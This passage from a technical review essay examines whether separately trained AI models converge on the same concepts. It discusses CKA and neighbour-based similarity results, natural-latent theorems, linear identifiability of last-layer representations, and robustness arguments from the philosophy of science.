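1 − CKA ≈ (1 − c) × n / (n + d)

where c is the score with unlimited inputs, n is the number of problems and d is the number of dimensions. If c and d are the same for both groups, going from 224 problems to 201 can reduce the shortfall by at most 10%. The actual reduction, from 0.170 to 0.103, is 39%. The researchers also tested four models without instruction tuning, where the group sizes would push the result the other way. The 173 hard problems scored 0.962 and the 100 easy ones 0.827, although the smaller group should have had the higher chance level.

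Different group sizes therefore can't explain the overall gap, but d might differ too. If hard problems produce vectors that spread over more directions, their chance level is higher even with equal numbers. The neighbour-based check avoids this problem because its chance level doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Models shared 64.5% of neighbours on hard problems and 58.4% on easy ones. The paper gives the number of neighbours as 5 in one place and 10 in another, but chance is 5% or less either way. The smaller set also makes the test slightly coarser. At the rate Shi and colleagues measured for pairs of vision models, this would raise the score by about 2%, but the score on hard problems is 10% higher. So the models agree far more than they would by chance, and they probably agree slightly more on hard problems.

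The results for individual subjects are less certain. Each subject has only 200 problems, and the published group sizes combine all four subjects. If mathematics has many hard problems and few easy ones, group size could produce the reversal. Unrelated vectors spread evenly over 300 dimensions would score 0.75 on 100 problems and 0.91 on 30. The neighbour score also shows the reversal, but with 30 problems and 10 neighbours its chance level would be 0.34. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because few methods give the right answer, so successful models must work alike. They say they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs a separate test.

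They present the overall pattern as the opposite of what the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts, but Huh and colleagues predicted that more capable models would be more alike, not that models would be more alike on easier questions. The pattern is still a useful warning, because on questions that people often get wrong, models could agree because they learned the same mistakes from the same text.

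### Shared information that may not affect the answer

Usama and Chang tested whether the models share information about their own success. They trained a probe on one model's vectors to predict whether that model would be right, then used the probe to predict a second model's success from the second model's vectors. The probe was right 66% of the time, only about three percentage points more than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%), though it beat this baseline for 78 of the 91 pairs.

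This small gain is hard to interpret. A probe has one weight for each dimension, so it can't be applied directly to a model of another width, and the method as described doesn't include a map between models. The probe may also have learned something simpler than correctness. If most models do worse in one subject, the probe could beat the baseline just by recognising the subject.

The researchers then removed the directions that the probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed, which would be about one answer in 70. On problems that at least ten models had solved, an average of 5.5% of answers changed across eight models, ranging from 3% to 7%. The paper gives no figure for removing an equal number of random directions, so we don't know whether even this small effect is specific to correctness.

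Usama and Chang call the shared information "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is present but has little effect on the answer. This may be true of the information they tested. A signal that a problem looks easy can predict success without helping to solve the problem. Removing such a signal would change few answers, even if the models shared everything they use to solve problems. In the sycophancy experiment with Llama and Qwen, shared latents did change behaviour, so the result doesn't extend to all shared information.

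### Untrained models are more alike than trained ones

Usama and Chang also compared models with random weights, a control missing from the studies of matched SAE latents. Across all 800 problems, CKA averaged 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models also scored higher on the neighbour score, 0.592 against 0.435, so the result is not just a product of width. The trained models' average CKA of 0.612 is also well below the 0.83 to 0.90 they had on the smaller groups of problems. The width artefact would predict this drop, because the chance level falls as the number of problems rises, but the averages may also cover different layers.

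Untrained models are probably so similar because random weights preserve much of the input, which is also why Heap and colleagues found single-word latents in them. Two problems that share many words or a layout therefore stay similar in any random network. Training then makes each model respond to more than the wording, and the models don't all do this in the same way.

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement between trained models comes from their shared architecture, and that learning drives models apart. Their scores show that learning drives models apart, at least for these models and problems, but not that the agreement comes from architecture, because two pairs of models can have similar scores but agree about different things. Untrained models may place two problems together because both mention trains, while trained models may place two together because both are about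 speed. Comparing the neighbours that trained models share with those that untrained models share would show how much of the agreement was there before training.

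## Theorems on when two learners must share a concept

The experiments so far measure how similar particular models are, so they can't show that a learner built differently would have to share the same concepts. A few theorems address this. One group grew out of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis and applies to any agent that explains its observations in a certain way. Another applies to a broad family of models that assign probabilities to possible outputs, including language models and many image classifiers.

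### Redundant information

*Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's research programme, separates the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis from what it calls the Redundant Information Hypothesis, which is one mathematical description of natural abstractions, based on information repeated across many separate parts of the world.

In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gives the DNA of trees as an example of a natural abstraction. Many trees are genetically similar, so sequencing one reveals a lot about others far away. If a single tree were all that remained of the Earth, much of its sequence would predict nothing elsewhere and would no longer be a natural abstraction. Wentworth also argues that people can usually learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if every conceivable grouping of things were a candidate meaning. But people also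 have similar brains, which could narrow down the candidates just as well.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned redundancy into theorems. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. The theorems use two properties of a hidden variable Λ:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
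- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent has both properties. In a simple example from an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, two pictures contain the same random green lines, and each also has random purple lines of its own. The green lines are a natural latent, because either picture reveals them and the pictures have nothing else in common. Adding the first picture's purple lines would preserve mediation but not redundancy, because the second picture doesn't reveal them. A single green line would be redundant, but it wouldn't mediate because the pictures also share the others.

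### A mediator determines anything redundant

Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant. The first theorem is that Λ determines R. The proof for two parts is short:

1. Fix a value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent.
2. f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are therefore independent too.
3. By redundancy, both of them equal R, so R is independent of itself.
4. If R takes some value with probability p, independence requires p = p × p, so p is 0 or 1.

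Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of R. Intuitively, anything the two parts have in common, including R, has to pass through the mediator.

The theorem about translation follows from this. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' hidden variables mediate, since a good explanation should account for everything that connects the two parts. If Alice's variable is also redundant, then any variable Bob could use determines it. Conversely, suppose every variable Bob could use determines Alice's. Bob could use X₁ itself, which mediates because nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once it is known, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant. Alice can therefore guarantee translation exactly when her variable is a natural latent.

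The assumption that Alice's variable mediates is necessary here. Otherwise she could use a constant, which anyone can translate but which explains nothing.

The result is appealing partly because Alice can check the conditions on her own internal structure without looking inside Bob. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that simple conditions on one agent's internal structure have consequences for another's. The result also implies that two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. In the exact case, two agents therefore can't have slightly different natural latents for the same pair of parts, which supports Wentworth's claim that natural concepts are spaced apart.

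### Temperature and coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two small, well-separated regions. Either region gives a precise estimate of the temperature. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, so an estimate from their average kinetic energy would typically be off by about 5 parts in a billion. Given the temperature, the detailed states are roughly independent, because chaotic collisions destroy any other connection between distant regions. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. This depends on equilibrium, because with a heater at one end, one region's temperature could no longer be inferred from the other's.

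Their numerical example shows how the theorem handles approximation. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each, which shows whether heads or tails were in the majority. The bias mediates exactly, since the flips are independent once it is known. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches almost always have the same median unless the bias is close to 0.5.

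Wentworth and Lorell calculated that someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's median (a fair coin flip has an uncertainty of 1 bit). In the theorem, the errors add up:

uncertainty about R given Λ ≤ mediation error + redundancy error for X₁ + redundancy error for X₂

They use 0.058 for both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so the bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so this bound is fairly tight.

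The median is not a natural latent, however, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them. If Carol knows only that heads were in the majority, learning the exact count in the first batch would still greatly improve her prediction of the second.

The bias is a better candidate, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly, so it can be redundant only after rounding. Rounding it into ten equal intervals leaves about 1 bit of shared information unexplained, and each batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the interval. Finer intervals leave less shared information unexplained but more uncertainty about the interval.

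This weakens the support for Wentworth's claim that natural concepts are spaced apart. Suppose Alice's intervals have boundaries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, while Bob's are at 0.05, 0.15 and so on. The two schemes are about equally good, but knowing Bob's interval usually leaves two equally likely candidates for Alice's. This is consistent with the theorem, whose error bound here is about 1.5 bits. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that the natural latent is the bias itself and not any rounded version of it. But the theorem doesn't rule out that learners with finite data could divide a graded quantity in slightly different ways.

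### Agreement among actual models is not enough

The guarantee covers every possible Bob. Agreement among a few actual models is much weaker evidence of naturality, because it may have another cause. Suppose two agents both store the green lines and the first picture's purple lines. Their variables are identical and both mediate, so the agents can translate perfectly between them. But the variable isn't a natural latent, and a third agent who stores only the green lines couldn't reconstruct it. Hundreds of agents could agree in this way if they all stored the whole first picture.

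The theorem also concludes only that Bob's variable determines Alice's, meaning that some function computes Alice's variable from Bob's. If Bob stores the whole first picture, his variable determines the green lines even though nothing in it represents them separately. A model could likewise satisfy the theorem without having a neuron, a direction or a sparse-autoencoder latent for the concept. Wentworth and Lorell offer two unproven intuitions for why real learners might represent natural latents more directly. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, which should suit a system with limited capacity, and it is also the largest redundant variable, which should suit a system that can't rely on any single input.

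The theorems are also limited to regularities in what the agents observe. In the gas example, X₁ and X₂ are regions of gas, but a language model observes text, whose regularities may not reflect divisions in the world. If X₁ and X₂ are two large collections of astrology columns, the stereotype about Scorpio can be inferred from either one, so it is redundant and every mediator must include it.

### How well language models meet the conditions

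Actual language models don't make identical predictions. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, its authors acknowledge that the theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always small disagreements between the agents about observables. They say a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction, avoids this problem. This limitation matters because language models of different sizes can differ substantially in how well they predict text.

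The agents must also divide the world into the same parts, and text has no obvious division. One option is to use the two halves of a document. Either half reveals the document's language, so the language is redundant and every mediator determines it. But the language isn't a natural latent, because the halves also share a topic, names and a style. A natural latent would have to include everything the halves have in common, which is far more than any individual feature that researchers match between models. The first theorem is therefore more useful for single concepts than the one about translation, since it requires only that the concept be redundant.

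That theorem still needs a mediator in the other model. In a transformer, the vectors stored for the first half of a document are a mediator, because the model's predictions about the second half depend on the first half only through them. But there are so many vectors that this resembles Bob storing the whole first picture. A model like Mamba, which compresses the past into a state of fixed size, would be a more interesting case.

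A natural latent may not exist. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and tomorrow's weather matches today's 80% of the time. The only variable that can be determined with certainty from either day's weather alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain the correlation between the two days. Two agents could then predict the weather equally well using different hidden variables, with no guarantee that either agent's variable could be translated into the other's.

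Wentworth and Lorell earlier worked with "stochastic" natural latents, which need not be deterministic functions of the observables and give weaker guarantees. They announced a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, at least approximately. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof, and the problem is still open.

Wentworth and Lorell cite children's word learning, interpretable features in neural networks, the success of merging networks, and the results of Huh and colleagues as evidence that concepts converge in practice. None of this tests for mediation or redundancy. A direct test could take a feature that several models share, check whether each half of a document reveals it, and measure how much of the connection between the halves it explains. Such tests may be lacking partly because the field is small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*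 estimates that it has the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers. Wentworth and Lorell also may not regard language models as the right test. One of them wrote on LessWrong that anyone trying to apply the work directly to these models is probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions.

### Identical outputs force a linear match

Theorems about how far a model's outputs determine its representations apply to language models much more directly, but they have less to do with concepts. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that compute the probability of output y for an input x as

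p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

For a language model, f(x) is the vector just before the final matrix, and g(y) is that matrix's vector for token y. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens a and b depends only on f(x) and the difference between the tokens' vectors:

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b))

If a second model, with functions f′ and g′, has exactly the same outputs, then for every input

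f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x) · (g′(a) − g′(b))

Suppose both models have width M. One chooses M pairs of tokens and puts their difference vectors in the rows of two matrices, L and L′. The M equations become L f(x) = L′ f′(x), so

f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x)

The same matrix L⁻¹L′ works for every input, so the two representations are equal up to a linear map. The proof requires L and L′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This condition needs at least M + 1 tokens whose vectors differ in enough directions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width M of at most 1,600, so the condition is easy to satisfy.

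The proof doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so two models that made identical predictions about random strings would match in the same way. A linear match between last layers therefore partly measures how similar the outputs are, and isn't separate evidence of shared concepts. However, the linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so even models with identical outputs may have different nearest neighbours and a low CKA.

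To test the prediction, Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers were much more correlated with each other than any of the three earlier layers they examined. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the models had different widths and didn't make identical predictions, but the result fits it. Usama and Chang found the opposite, with CKA falling sharply in later layers. Their models came from different families, and CKA penalises the stretching that SVCCA ignores, so both results can be right.

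In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to models of different widths that share a vocabulary. If two such models produce identical outputs, the parts of their representations that affect the outputs are related by a linear map, while the remaining parts can differ in any way.

They also used this to explain some of the regular patterns in language models. For example, the difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the space that affects the outputs, the two differences are parallel exactly when log [p(easy)/p(easiest)] is a fixed multiple of log [p(lucky)/p(luckiest)] in every context, so whether they are parallel depends only on the model's predictions. Under suitable conditions, several such linear properties hold either in all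 models with the same predictions or in none of them, so finding one in a second such model adds no information.

### Nearly identical outputs do not

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so it matters whether the result still holds when the outputs differ slightly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that it may not. They measured how much two models' predictions differ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the loss that language models minimise in training.

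Nielsen and colleagues construct two models that arrange the label vectors around a circle in different orders. For example, "cat" might be next to "dog" in one model and next to "truck" in the other. In both models, each input's vector lies closest to the correct label's vector. If the label vectors are long, both models give the correct label a probability near 1, and the different order affects only the tiny probabilities of the wrong labels. Increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001.

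They also looked for this in practice by training image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one run, the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a canonical correlation of only 0.55, so similar performance doesn't imply similar representations. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which means their predictions were quite different, so this isn't an example of networks with nearly equal predictions but dissimilar representations.

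Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure of closeness that does guarantee a linear match. Logits are the scores f(x) · g(y) before the model converts them into probabilities. If two models' logits, centred to average zero, are close enough for all labels, including very unlikely ones, their last-layer representations must be close to a linear match. A small KL divergence guarantees this only weakly:

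(logit distance)² ≤ [4(log τ)² / τ] × KL divergence

Here τ is the lowest probability that either model gives to any label. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in brackets is at least 23 million. With a KL divergence of 0.01, the bound on the squared logit distance would be about 230,000 at best, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

In an experiment with bird pictures, they trained a teacher network to recognise 33 classes while also making attributes such as crest colour easy to read from its last layer. They then trained students to copy the teacher's predictions. All the students identified the class about as well as the teacher, but differed greatly in how well a linear classifier could recover the attributes from their last layer:

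| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Student trained on logits (absolute differences) | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Student trained on logits (squared differences) | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Chance is about 0.03. The student trained on KL divergence had almost entirely lost the teacher's linear representation of the attributes, although it was slightly better at naming the class. The information may still have been present in a non-linear form or in earlier layers. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet run such experiments on language models, where the next word is often uncertain, so training constrains the probabilities of more alternatives.

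Similar prediction loss alone wouldn't explain a close match between language models' last layers. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the way networks learn early in training may contribute. In their 2025 experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. Measuring both logit distance and representational similarity between pairs of models would show how much of the match their outputs account for.

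These results apply only to the last layer, but most of the cross-model feature matches came from earlier layers. Extending the results to earlier layers is an open problem. No theorem yet shows that those matches follow from similar outputs, or that they had to occur.

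## When agreement between models is independent evidence

No theorem guarantees that models' features will match, so the matches are evidence that could have more than one explanation. Scientists often trust a result more when several methods agree on it. Philosophers of science call this reasoning a robustness argument and have studied in detail when it works or fails.

### Many routes to one result

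Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes the procedure in four steps. One collects several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving something, looks for what stays the same across them, works out what that sameness depends on, and explains where it fails. Wimsatt treats whatever stays the same as more likely to be real. For example, people trust that a table is there because they see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way.

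If each of m methods has probability p of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the probability that they are all wrong is pᵐ. For example, three such methods that are each wrong 30% of the time are all wrong 2.7% of the time.

The usual historical example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The physicist Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of measuring it, using phenomena as different as the jitter of grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The results all fell between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, quoted in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017), thought such agreement would be a miracle if matter were not made of atoms.

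Perrin's case is stronger than any comparison of language models so far. His methods relied on different areas of physics, and they agreed on a number that could have been many times larger or smaller. Two latents both labeled "birds" are a much looser match.

### When the methods share a flaw

The biologist Richard Levins applied the same reasoning to mathematical models in 1966. Every model of a population makes false simplifying assumptions, so Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. If they all give the same result, the result probably follows from the shared assumption and not from the simplifications.

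Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that such models can't be independent, because the method requires them to share an assumption. They also objected that comparing models with one another is not an empirical test. The second objection applies only partly to language models, since they learn from a record of real observations. But if five of them learn from the same record, the last four add little evidence, like the extra copies of the morning paper that Wittgenstein imagined someone buying to make sure that what it says is true.

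Wimsatt describes a case in which shared assumptions misled a field. Biologists had built a dozen models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help a group survive. Nearly all the models implied that group selection rarely matters. Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overpower selection between individuals. He went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that each worked against group selection. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. The models shared assumptions even though the modellers included both supporters and critics of group selection.

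Shared laboratory technique can have the same effect. Stegenga and Menon recount that in the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both light and electron microscopes saw a new structure inside bacteria, which they named the mesosome. Later work showed that their sample preparation had created it. Sparse autoencoders could produce a similar artifact in comparisons of language models, because researchers often apply the same kind of autoencoder to every model they compare.

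But a shared weak point doesn't make the conclusion false. In 1944, Oswald Avery and colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA can transfer inherited traits between bacteria. All six depended on the same purified extract. Critics reasonably pointed out that the extract might contain up to 5% protein, but Avery's conclusion was correct.

Methods can have some things in common and still provide independent evidence. Stegenga and Menon argue that a shared assumption is harmless if it is well established. For example, all language models multiply vectors by matrices, but nobody has suggested how this alone could give them a concept of gold.

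### Five agreeing models

A calculation shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose the probability that some concept is natural is 0.2 before anyone looks inside a model. If it is natural, each model has a 0.9 chance of learning it. If it isn't, the chance is 0.3. When five models all have the concept and their results are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(natural | five agree) = (0.2 × 0.9⁵) / (0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.3⁵) = 0.98

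Now suppose the 0.3 has a different origin. A quarter of the concepts that aren't natural have a shared cause, such as a stereotype that appears throughout the training text. Each model has a 0.9 chance of learning a concept of this kind, and a 0.1 chance of learning one without a shared cause. The average for a single model is still 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But the chance that all five models learn a concept that isn't natural is now

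0.25 × 0.9⁵ + 0.75 × 0.1⁵ = 0.148

which is about 60 times the 0.3⁵ = 0.0024 of the independent case. The probability that the concept is natural changes as follows:

| Models that have the concept | Independent results | Possible shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

If a shared cause could explain the agreement, the probability that a concept is natural would still be 0.50 after a hundred models agreed. Agreement soon rules out concepts that are neither natural nor due to a shared cause. That leaves natural concepts, with a prior probability of 0.2, and concepts due to a shared cause, with a prior of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Adding more models of the same kind can't separate the two, because the models would agree equally in either case.

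The real figure for shared causes could be much higher than a quarter. If every candidate concept is common in the training text, and the text alone gives each model a 0.9 chance of learning it, agreement provides no evidence and the probability stays at 0.2.

Agreement between models can even be evidence against a concept. Stegenga and Menon describe a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The murderer has blond hair and type A blood, and each trait is more common among the La Jolla suspects (60%) than among the others (40%). But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. Either trait alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, but together they lower it to 33%.

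The same could happen with language models if they learn human conventions more reliably than natural concepts. Suppose each model has a 0.7 chance of learning a natural concept and a 0.95 chance of learning one with a shared cause. If one model has the concept, the probability that it is natural rises from 0.2 to 0.36, but if five models all have it, the probability falls to 0.18. This is plausible, since Lan and colleagues found a closer match for the names of the months than for words about nature.

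The result also depends on the prior probability. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.2, five fully independent agreements raise the probability to only 0.71. Stegenga and Menon warn more generally that showing that a robustness argument raises a hypothesis's probability falls far short of showing that it justifies realism about the hypothesis.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Full independence may be the wrong requirement. Schupbach (2018) points out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that many persuasive experiments are nearly identical to one another. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He tried pollen from other plants, which ruled out the shape of the first grains as the cause. Then he tried powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments had almost everything in common, so an error in one would probably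 have affected the others. Each new experiment still mattered because it eliminated an explanation that the earlier ones had left open.

On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support if the favoured hypothesis predicts that the method will give the same result and some remaining rival predicts that it won't. The amount of support depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier results.

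In the example with five agreeing models, the shared cause and the natural concept are equally plausible and fit the results equally well. Adding any number of models with the same training text would leave the probability that the concept is natural at 0.50. But suppose researchers train a sixth model on text without the stereotype, so that it has only a 0.1 chance of learning the concept if the concept isn't natural. The probability then rises to 0.90 if this model has the concept too, and falls to 0.10 if it doesn't.

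### Bird names in New Guinea

A well-known case of agreement between people raises the same issue. The zoologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea in 1928 and reported that the local people had 136 names for the 137 species he distinguished. They had not learned their categories from European zoology, so the match seems to show that they and Mayr had both found divisions that exist in nature.

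But all the observers were human, with the same kind of eyes and memory, and they noticed animals of about the same size. Perhaps people would sort these birds the same way even if the biological boundaries lay elsewhere. Asking a third or fourth community would not rule this out.

Zoologists can check whether two kinds of bird interbreed, and geneticists can compare their DNA. These tests depend less on how birds look to people, so if they put the boundaries between kinds in the same places as the names do, human perception alone can't explain the match. Birds are a favourable case, because different species in one area seldom interbreed and often have visible differences.

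Agreement is weaker for broader categories. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer found that the Kalam people of highland New Guinea group bats with birds but exclude the cassowary, a large flightless bird. The general concept "bird" is therefore less widely shared than many of the species within it.

Language models learn bird categories mostly from what people have written, so they inherit whatever human perception contributed to those categories. If ten models agree on the difference between a sparrow and a finch, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the fact that English-speaking writers agree on it.

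### Climate models

Climate models are the closest parallel to a set of large AI models. Research groups build them separately, but borrow code from one another, use similar approximations for processes such as cloud formation, and compare their results with the same weather records. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) considered arguments that when such models agree on a hypothesis about future climate change, the hypothesis is likely to be true, scientists should be much more confident in it, or their evidence for it is more secure. Parker concluded that none of these arguments worked for the climate models of the time. This conclusion is only about agreement between models, and doesn't cast doubt on the other evidence for global warming.

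According to Corey Dethier, most philosophers who write on the subject now seem to accept that agreement between climate models gives little support to hypotheses about the future. Dethier thinks the problem is relying on agreement, not the models themselves, and expects that scientists can learn more from the same models in other ways.

Elisabeth Lloyd is more optimistic about what agreement can show. In an argument Schupbach cites, she considers fourteen climate models that differ in many ways but all include greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming, and infers that greenhouse gases cause warming in the real world too. The models have also reproduced the warming of the 20th century, so their shared assumption has support beyond their agreement. Aki Lehtinen similarly argues that robustness confirms a result by strengthening its indirect links to empirical evidence, not by making the result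 highly probable on its own.

A concept that many language models share could gain support from successful predictions about new cases. For example, correct predictions about new samples of gold support the concept of gold, whether one model has it or a hundred do.

### What language models have in common

The list of possible shared causes is long:

- **Web text.** Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, list large models that trained on some of the same sources, including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), Wikipedia and collections of books.
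- **Tokenization.** Common words usually get a token of their own, which makes it easy for any model to form a feature for that word. Models with the same tokenizer also share its arbitrary choices about rarer words.
- **Transformer design.** Entropy neurons recur in models from several developers, probably because these models all rescale their last vector.
- **Training objective.** Predicting the next token rewards any feature that helps to predict wording, whether or not it matches a division in the world.
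- **Synthetic data.** Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, which could spread one model's peculiar concepts to many others. The strength of this effect is uncertain, since Nielsen and colleagues showed that a student network can copy its teacher's predictions without keeping the teacher's representations.

Each comparison between models removes some of these causes and leaves others in place:

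| Comparison | What it removes | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-2 models | Starting weights | Text, tokenizer, design, objective |
| Pythia and Mamba | Transformer design | Text, tokenizer, objective |
| Four models in SharedSAE | Tokenizer, some of the text | Much web text, broadly similar design, objective, and the dictionary itself |
| Language models and vision models trained only on images | Text, tokenizer, objective | Transformer design, and people's choice of what to photograph and describe |

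Comparing language models with vision models removes the most shared causes, so it gives the best evidence against the training text being the only cause of agreement. The agreement is also some of the weakest, far below that between two models of the same kind. Part of this gap may come from removing shared causes, but pictures and captions also contain different information, so the gap can't be used to measure how much the shared causes contribute.

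The comparison between Pythia and Mamba helps rule out only one cause of agreement, the transformer design. Their SAE latents matched well even though Mamba isn't a transformer, so that design is probably not the main reason for the matches.

### Experiments on shared data and tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues tested two of these causes by varying how many training examples models shared and how much their tasks overlapped. The language experiments included small GPT-style models trained on Shakespeare and on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models.

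Data overlap and task overlap both went with greater similarity, and the effect was strongest when they were combined. The mutual information between overlap and similarity, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other, was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks and 0.747 for both. A later, more cautious version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, reports clear evidence for models that classify images or text, but weaker trends for models that generate text, which matter most here.

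The weaker trends don't show that training text is unimportant, because two models can have no training examples in common and still learn from the same kind of text. If two models each train on a different half of TinyStories, both halves will contain similar children, animals and parks. Likewise, different astrology columns can repeat the same stereotype about Scorpio. Measuring the stereotype's influence would require a source that doesn't contain it.

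The effect of tasks fits the argument by Huh and colleagues that few representations suit many tasks at once. But people choose the tasks, so models might instead converge on whatever distinctions are useful for those tasks, and other tasks might favour different ones. The experiments also can't show how much architecture contributes, because Li, Vu and colleagues compared models with the same architecture.

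The later version adds that adversarial examples transfer more easily between vision models with more similar representations. Similar models therefore tend to share some weaknesses as well as correct categories.

The measured similarity between two models can also depend on the test data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) examined whether pairs of vision models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another. This held more reliably for models trained on unlabeled images than for image classifiers or models trained on images with text. A high score on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how two models compare on others.

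### Agreement between insensitive methods

Five thermometers stuck at 20 degrees agree perfectly, but they don't measure temperature. Wimsatt discusses a safeguard against this, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske called discriminant validity. Researchers must show that their methods agree and that the results would change if the thing they measure changed.

High CKA scores often fail this test, since untrained language models can score higher than trained ones. Usama and Chang also found that pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.951 on problems where their answers differed and 0.906 where they agreed. The average was 0.959 where both models were wrong and 0.897 where both were right. These groups contain different numbers of problems, and CKA is inflated in small groups, so the differences may not be real. But these scores are not evidence that models' representations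 are more alike when the models are right.

### What a better test would vary

A better test would start with concepts whose status is already fairly clear. Chemical elements and bird species could serve as natural concepts, and zodiac signs and months as conventions. If models share both kinds equally often, sharing alone can't identify natural concepts. Researchers could also invent a convention, such as a set of personality traits for people born in a particular week, and add it to the training text of some models but not others. This would show how often text alone creates a shared feature, a rate that was assumed in the calculation above.

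The models would then need to differ in each suspected cause. Some could read raw bytes instead of tokens, use an architecture like Mamba, or learn by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Some could train only on text from before language models were common, which would exclude most synthetic data.

The causes need to be tested in combination, not just one at a time. Suppose a feature for Scorpio can come either from astrology columns or from synthetic text that repeats them. Removing only one source leaves the feature in place, so a researcher who tested each removal separately would wrongly conclude that neither source was responsible. With two settings for each of the five causes listed above, testing every combination takes 32 models, which is practical if the models are small.

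The source of the data is the hardest cause of agreement to vary. English and Chinese web pages share many ideas because of translation and trade, even though they have different authors. Records from instruments such as weather stations or chemical sensors would depend less on what people write, although people still decide what to measure.

Failures would be as useful as successes. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) points out that scientists can learn from finding that a result is not robust. If a feature disappears only when the tokenizer changes, the tokenizer probably created it. If it disappears only when the models learn from a different source, it may have come from a convention in the original text, or the new source may contain too little information about a real division.

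## What the models are converging on

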